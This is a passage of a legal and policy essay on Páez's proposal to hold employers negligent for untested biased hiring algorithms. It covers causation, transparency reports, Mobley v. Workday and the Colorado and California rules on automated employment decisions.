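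In the last case, the company's test shows pass rates of 50% and 35%, and a manager files the report and launches the model anyway. Páez's first standard, read literally, excuses the company because it took a precaution. He also says that harm "only becomes unforeseeable" once the employer has taken such measures, but a test that reveals bias makes the harm more foreseeable. A careful employer can instead show that it acted reasonably despite a foreseeable risk. The defence belongs under breach, and it should depend on how the employer responded to the test result.

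Páez's rule has an advantage over a regime in which employers fear what a test might reveal. If a company avoided testing so as not to create evidence against itself, that alone would put it in breach.

### Whether testing would have helped this applicant

To establish liability, the plaintiff must show that the employer breached its duty and that the breach caused her harm. Páez says that if the employer had validated the model, the harm "would probably not have occurred". This assumes that validation would have found the fault, that the employer would have fixed it, and that the plaintiff would then have got the job.

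The last assumption is the weakest. The company's model rejected 65 of the 100 women and passed 35. The fairer model passes 44, so it would have passed at least nine of the 65. The number could be higher, because the fairer model might also reject some of the women the first had passed. But if the two models mostly agree, a woman picked at random from the 65 has only about a one in seven chance of being someone the fairer model would have passed, and civil courts usually require a plaintiff to show that causation is more likely than not. Even if she had passed, she would have been one of 94 people to pass the screening for a single job.

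A court could run her application through the fairer model, but another equally accurate and fair model might pass a different 44 women. Selbst raises the same problem with defective products. He sees no principled way to decide whether a sound system would have made the same error.

Páez shifts the burden on proximate cause to the employer, but he treats the lack of testing as enough to establish actual cause. For most rejected applicants to win, the law would have to presume actual cause as well and let the employer prove that the applicant would have been rejected anyway. It could also compensate applicants for a lost chance instead of a lost job.

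### Accuracy and the need for legislation

An employer might object that a fairer model would perform worse. Páez answers in a footnote that a model with many features gives the employer room to experiment until it finds a tolerable trade-off. This is plausible, given what computer scientists have since found about equally accurate models. But it undercuts his earlier claim that nobody can tell whether a black box has a better alternative.

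He adds that if the model is still fairer and more accurate than a traditional hiring process, the result should be acceptable to both sides. An applicant has reason to disagree, because the last step of disparate impact analysis compares the employer's practice with the best available alternative, while Páez's test would compare it with the process it replaced. A company that replaced very biased managers with a moderately biased model would pass his test, even if it could have had a fair model for the same price.

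Páez accepts that his proposal would need a change in tort law. Amending Title VII would be more direct, because that statute imposes the duty not to discriminate and places the burden of proving an alternative on the plaintiff. Congress would have to choose one of his three standards of care and decide who must prove that the applicant was denied the job because of the lack of testing.

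## What due care would require of employers and developers

An employer that has to show it took care needs a record of what it did. Páez would have it keep an algorithmic transparency report, a standard document that Costa, Cheung and Langenkamp (2020) proposed in *Hiring Fairly in the Age of Algorithms*. In his scheme, a court would use the report to decide whether the employer took precautions, and other employers could read it to learn from a model's faults before building a similar one.

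### Algorithmic transparency reports

The reports cover four categories, to which Páez adds a fifth, History. For the invented logistics company, the entries might look like this:

- **Intent:** the model predicts which applicants will do well as supervisors.
- **Dataset:** the company trained the model on the records of past staff, with managers' ratings as the label, and tested it on 1,000 of them. The entry breaks the records down by sex and race.
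- **Metrics:** the model judged 800 of the 1,000 correctly. It passed 50% of the men and 35% of the women who applied, against a fairness threshold of four-fifths.
- **Applications:** the model rejects applicants before a recruiter reads anything.
- **History:** an earlier version gave lower scores to people with career breaks, and the company removed that variable.

The History entry describes the limitations and risks of earlier versions and what the employer did about them. Such an entry would have been useful for Amazon's project, which the company scrapped after its engineers corrected one bias against women but could not guarantee that there were no others.

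A company could fill in all five entries and still disclose little. If the logistics company reported only its 80% accuracy under Metrics, nobody could see the gap between men and women. Páez only outlines the categories, so much would depend on who decides what each must contain.

Costa and colleagues wanted the law to require employers to publish these reports, so that advocacy groups could hold employers to account and the Justice Department could sue. They also describe a fictional vendor, Acme, whose clients notice that their workforces are becoming whiter and more male. Acme replies that its scientists take care of bias and that the details are proprietary. An employer that buys from such a vendor could not complete the Dataset or History entries.

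### The comparison with drug trials

Páez compares an untested hiring model to a new drug. Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people, are mainly meant to detect harm. Most unsuccessful trials go unpublished, so researchers who later work on a similar molecule overestimate its safety.

Unreported failures can make a company greatly underestimate the chance that its own model is biased. Suppose ten companies built similar résumé models, and six of them found theirs to be biased and quietly scrapped them. An eleventh company that knew all ten results would put the chance that its own model is biased at about 60%. If it had heard only of the four successes, it might say 10%. The company then runs a test that catches 80% of biased models and wrongly flags 10% of fair ones, and its model passes. Starting from 60%, the chance of bias is still (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 25%.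 Starting from 10%, it is 2.4%, and the company would probably go ahead. Páez concludes that an employer that ignores the reports on similar models has failed to take reasonable care.

But a molecule is the same substance in every trial, whereas a model's bias depends on its training data and on who applies. Two companies could train the same type of model on different staff records and get opposite biases. Páez does not explain which models belong to the same family, so it is unclear which failures an employer would have to know about.

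Employers can test a model on old records without putting anyone at risk, unlike a drug company running a first human trial. It therefore seems fair to expect more testing from employers, although old records do not show how rejected applicants would have performed.

The comparison with drug trials also weakens the case for Páez's preference for voluntary standards. Drug companies need a regulator's approval to sell a product, yet by his own account most of their failed Phase 1 trials go unpublished. Employers don't need anyone's approval to use a hiring model, and an honest History entry would help a plaintiff prove that they knew of the risk, so most seem unlikely to volunteer one.

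### The legal risk of correcting a model

To test for bias, an employer needs to know the sex and race of the people in its data. Páez cites Manish Raghavan and three colleagues, who studied hiring vendors and warned that it might be impossible to remove bias without this information, but that using it could expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment.

The danger depends on what the employer does with the information. Comparing pass rates by sex changes nobody's result. If the logistics company switches to its second model, which passes 44 women instead of 35, it still applies the same criteria to everyone. But it could not add points to women's scores, because Title VII has expressly prohibited adjusting test scores by sex or race since 1991.

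An employer's legal risk also depends on when it changes a model. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that compares models before screening anyone is therefore at less risk than one that replaces a model after seeing who passed, although some gaps appear only with real applicants.

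### Voluntary standards or a duty to audit

Páez wants an independent certifying body to set voluntary industry standards for employers. He rejects a checklist of formal requirements because he thinks finding a new model's harmful effects requires experiments.

He contrasts this with "discrimination per se", a proposal by the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa. Under it, an employer's failure to audit its hiring system and correct any disparate impact would be prima facie evidence of intent, meaning enough to prove intent unless the employer rebuts it. Ajunwa models the idea on negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as carelessness. For example, a driver who runs a red light usually can't argue that doing so was reasonable. Ajunwa's version would need a statute that requires audits.

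Páez objects that Ajunwa's proposal goes against a trend away from strict liability and towards reasonable care. The objection fails, because an employer that audited its system and corrected what it found would have a good answer to Ajunwa's claim, which it would not have under strict liability. Her rule requires correction as well as an audit, so it also covers a company that finds a gap and does nothing about it. Inferring intent is the weaker part of her rule, because a company may have skipped the audit only because nobody thought of it. Páez's term for that, negligence, is more accurate. But Ajunwa's label would help applicants more, because a finding of intent would let them claim compensatory damages.

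Courts can use a voluntary standard as evidence of what reasonable care involves, but the standard is not conclusive. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most of the industry did not use them. By the same reasoning, a certificate would not protect an employer if the standard behind it were too lax. An employer without a certificate could argue that certification was optional.

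The standard would matter much more if the burden of proof moved to employers, as Páez proposes, because a certificate would then be the easiest way for them to show they had taken precautions. On its own, the standard would give a rejected applicant little help.

### Vendors and Mobley v. Workday

Páez leaves open whether vendors should be liable under Title VII, although he ends by comparing those that keep their methods secret to sellers of snake oil. *Mobley v. Workday* has since partly answered that question. Derek Mobley alleges discrimination by race, age and disability, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024).

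The court rejected Mobley's first attempt in January 2024 because he had not shown that Workday was an employment agency, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. He then argued that Workday was an agent of the employers that used its software. In July the court found this plausible, because those employers had allegedly given Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview. The court reasoned that employers could otherwise escape liability by delegating their hiring, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*. The court dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination, as Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* notes.

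A court preliminarily approved a collective action in 2025, which allows Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join. Workday can present its own evidence after both sides have exchanged documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

In June 2026 Workday argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply, though it is a California company. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reported that the judge called the argument "odd". Later that month the judge refused to dismiss the claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026).

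That was the latest ruling reported as of December 2026. None of the rulings decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The 2024 decision assumed Mobley's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so he still has to prove that employers delegated these decisions. A vendor whose software only sorts applications for a recruiter to read would have a better defence.

If the agent theory holds, vendors will face liability for disparate impact, and taking care will not be a complete defence. In that respect the theory goes further than Páez's proposal would, even for employers.

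Páez also suggests that the model itself could be treated as a negligently trained employee. Employers can be liable for careless training if the employee then harms someone, and he suggests that giving a model some form of personhood would extend this liability to software. It is not clear why the model would have to be a person, since the people who trained it were the careless ones and his main proposal already makes their employer liable. The comparison is more useful for dividing responsibility between vendor and employer. A vendor's model is something like a temporary worker whom an agency trains and a client supervises, and either the agency or the client could be at fault.

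### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) wrote a duty of care into law. It would have required developers of decision systems, and the companies that deploy them, to take reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" in hiring, lending, housing and several other areas.

Deployers would have had to run a risk management program and, at least once a year, assess each system and check that it was not discriminating. A deployer that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Small deployers would have been exempt from some of these duties unless they trained a system on their own data, as the logistics company did.

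The act assigned the burden of proof differently than Páez would. A company that had complied with these requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption. The act did not presume that companies that had not complied lacked reasonable care, although skipping an assessment was itself a violation. Páez would start by presuming that the model is biased and require the employer to rebut that presumption.

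The three versions of the logistics company's case show how this might have worked. If the company never checked its model for discrimination, it would have broken the act. If it complied fully but its test missed the bias, the presumption would probably have protected it. If it found the bias and launched the model anyway, the attorney general could have used the company's own report to rebut the presumption. A standard of reasonable care should produce these results.

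The company did carry the burden of proof for one defence. It had to prove both that it had found and cured a violation itself and that it otherwise followed a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such a defence is one way to give a voluntary standard legal force, but these frameworks deal largely with how a company manages risk and do not replace the experiments that Páez wants.

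Under the act, the company would have had to tell the rejected woman the main reasons for her rejection, how much the system contributed to it and what types of data the system used. She could not have sued under the act, which only the attorney general could enforce. She could still have sued under existing discrimination law, where the presumption of reasonable care did not apply.

### Repeal and replacement

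The act never operated as planned. Governor Jared Polis had signed it with "reservations", according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). A bill passed in 2025 postponed the start date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that parts of the act violated the First Amendment and the Equal Protection Clause, and the Justice Department moved to join the case. The legislature then passed a replacement in less than two weeks, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

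Colorado lawmakers voted to repeal the 2024 act before it was due to start, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) makes the repeal effective only on 1 January 2027. That seems to leave the old act on the books for six months, though this had little practical effect. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) calls the act "never implemented", and Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported in October that xAI's suit was continuing and enforcement was on hold.

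The table compares the two acts.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | None |
| Limitations developers must disclose to deployers | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Deployer's impact assessment | At least yearly | None |
| Records to keep for three years | Impact assessments | Records showing compliance, such as version numbers and changelogs |
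| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

Dropping "reasonably foreseeable" weakens the incentive to test. A developer that never compares pass rates by sex knows of no gap to disclose, but under Páez's rule its failure to test would count against it. The changelogs resemble his History category, but developers do not have to publish them.

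The new act also has a gap where Páez's argument is strongest. A company that builds a system only for its own use does not count as a developer, so the logistics company would not have to document its model's limitations. It would still have to notify applicants, keep records and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain the model's role. Applicants could ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable.

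The act has more effect on vendors. When someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. Complying with the act is not a defence. To divide fault, a court will probably have to ask who should have tested the model and who ignored the results. Negligence may therefore affect who pays even in a disparate impact case, where liability itself does not depend on carelessness.

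Enforcement looks limited. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but the legislature budgeted only $46,190 for the first year, assuming the attorney general's department would need less than half of one additional employee's time.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The department published a draft in August and held a hearing on 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The latest reported version is an interim draft of 6 October.

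The main dispute relevant to hiring is about when a system has influenced a decision. The interim draft would presume influence if the decision-maker looked at the system's output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. The US Chamber of Commerce objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently. Crenshaw (2026) sets out the Chamber's case in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

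The Chamber is right that agreement does not prove influence. But the employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the recruiter reviewed the application independently, while the applicant has no way to find out whether that happened. EPIC and two other advocacy groups welcome the rules as a step forward but have the opposite complaint: they say some provisions would let deployers evade responsibility.

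### California's employment regulations

California's approach is closer to Páez's, though it creates no new duty of care. Its Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, which took effect in October 2025, make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. A court can consider how good and how recent the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded. The state's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect in January 2027.

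The logistics company's failure to test its model would therefore count against it in California, as would failing to act on a bad result. But the employment regulations do not presume that an untested model is biased, so a rejected applicant would still have to show that the company's model was biased.
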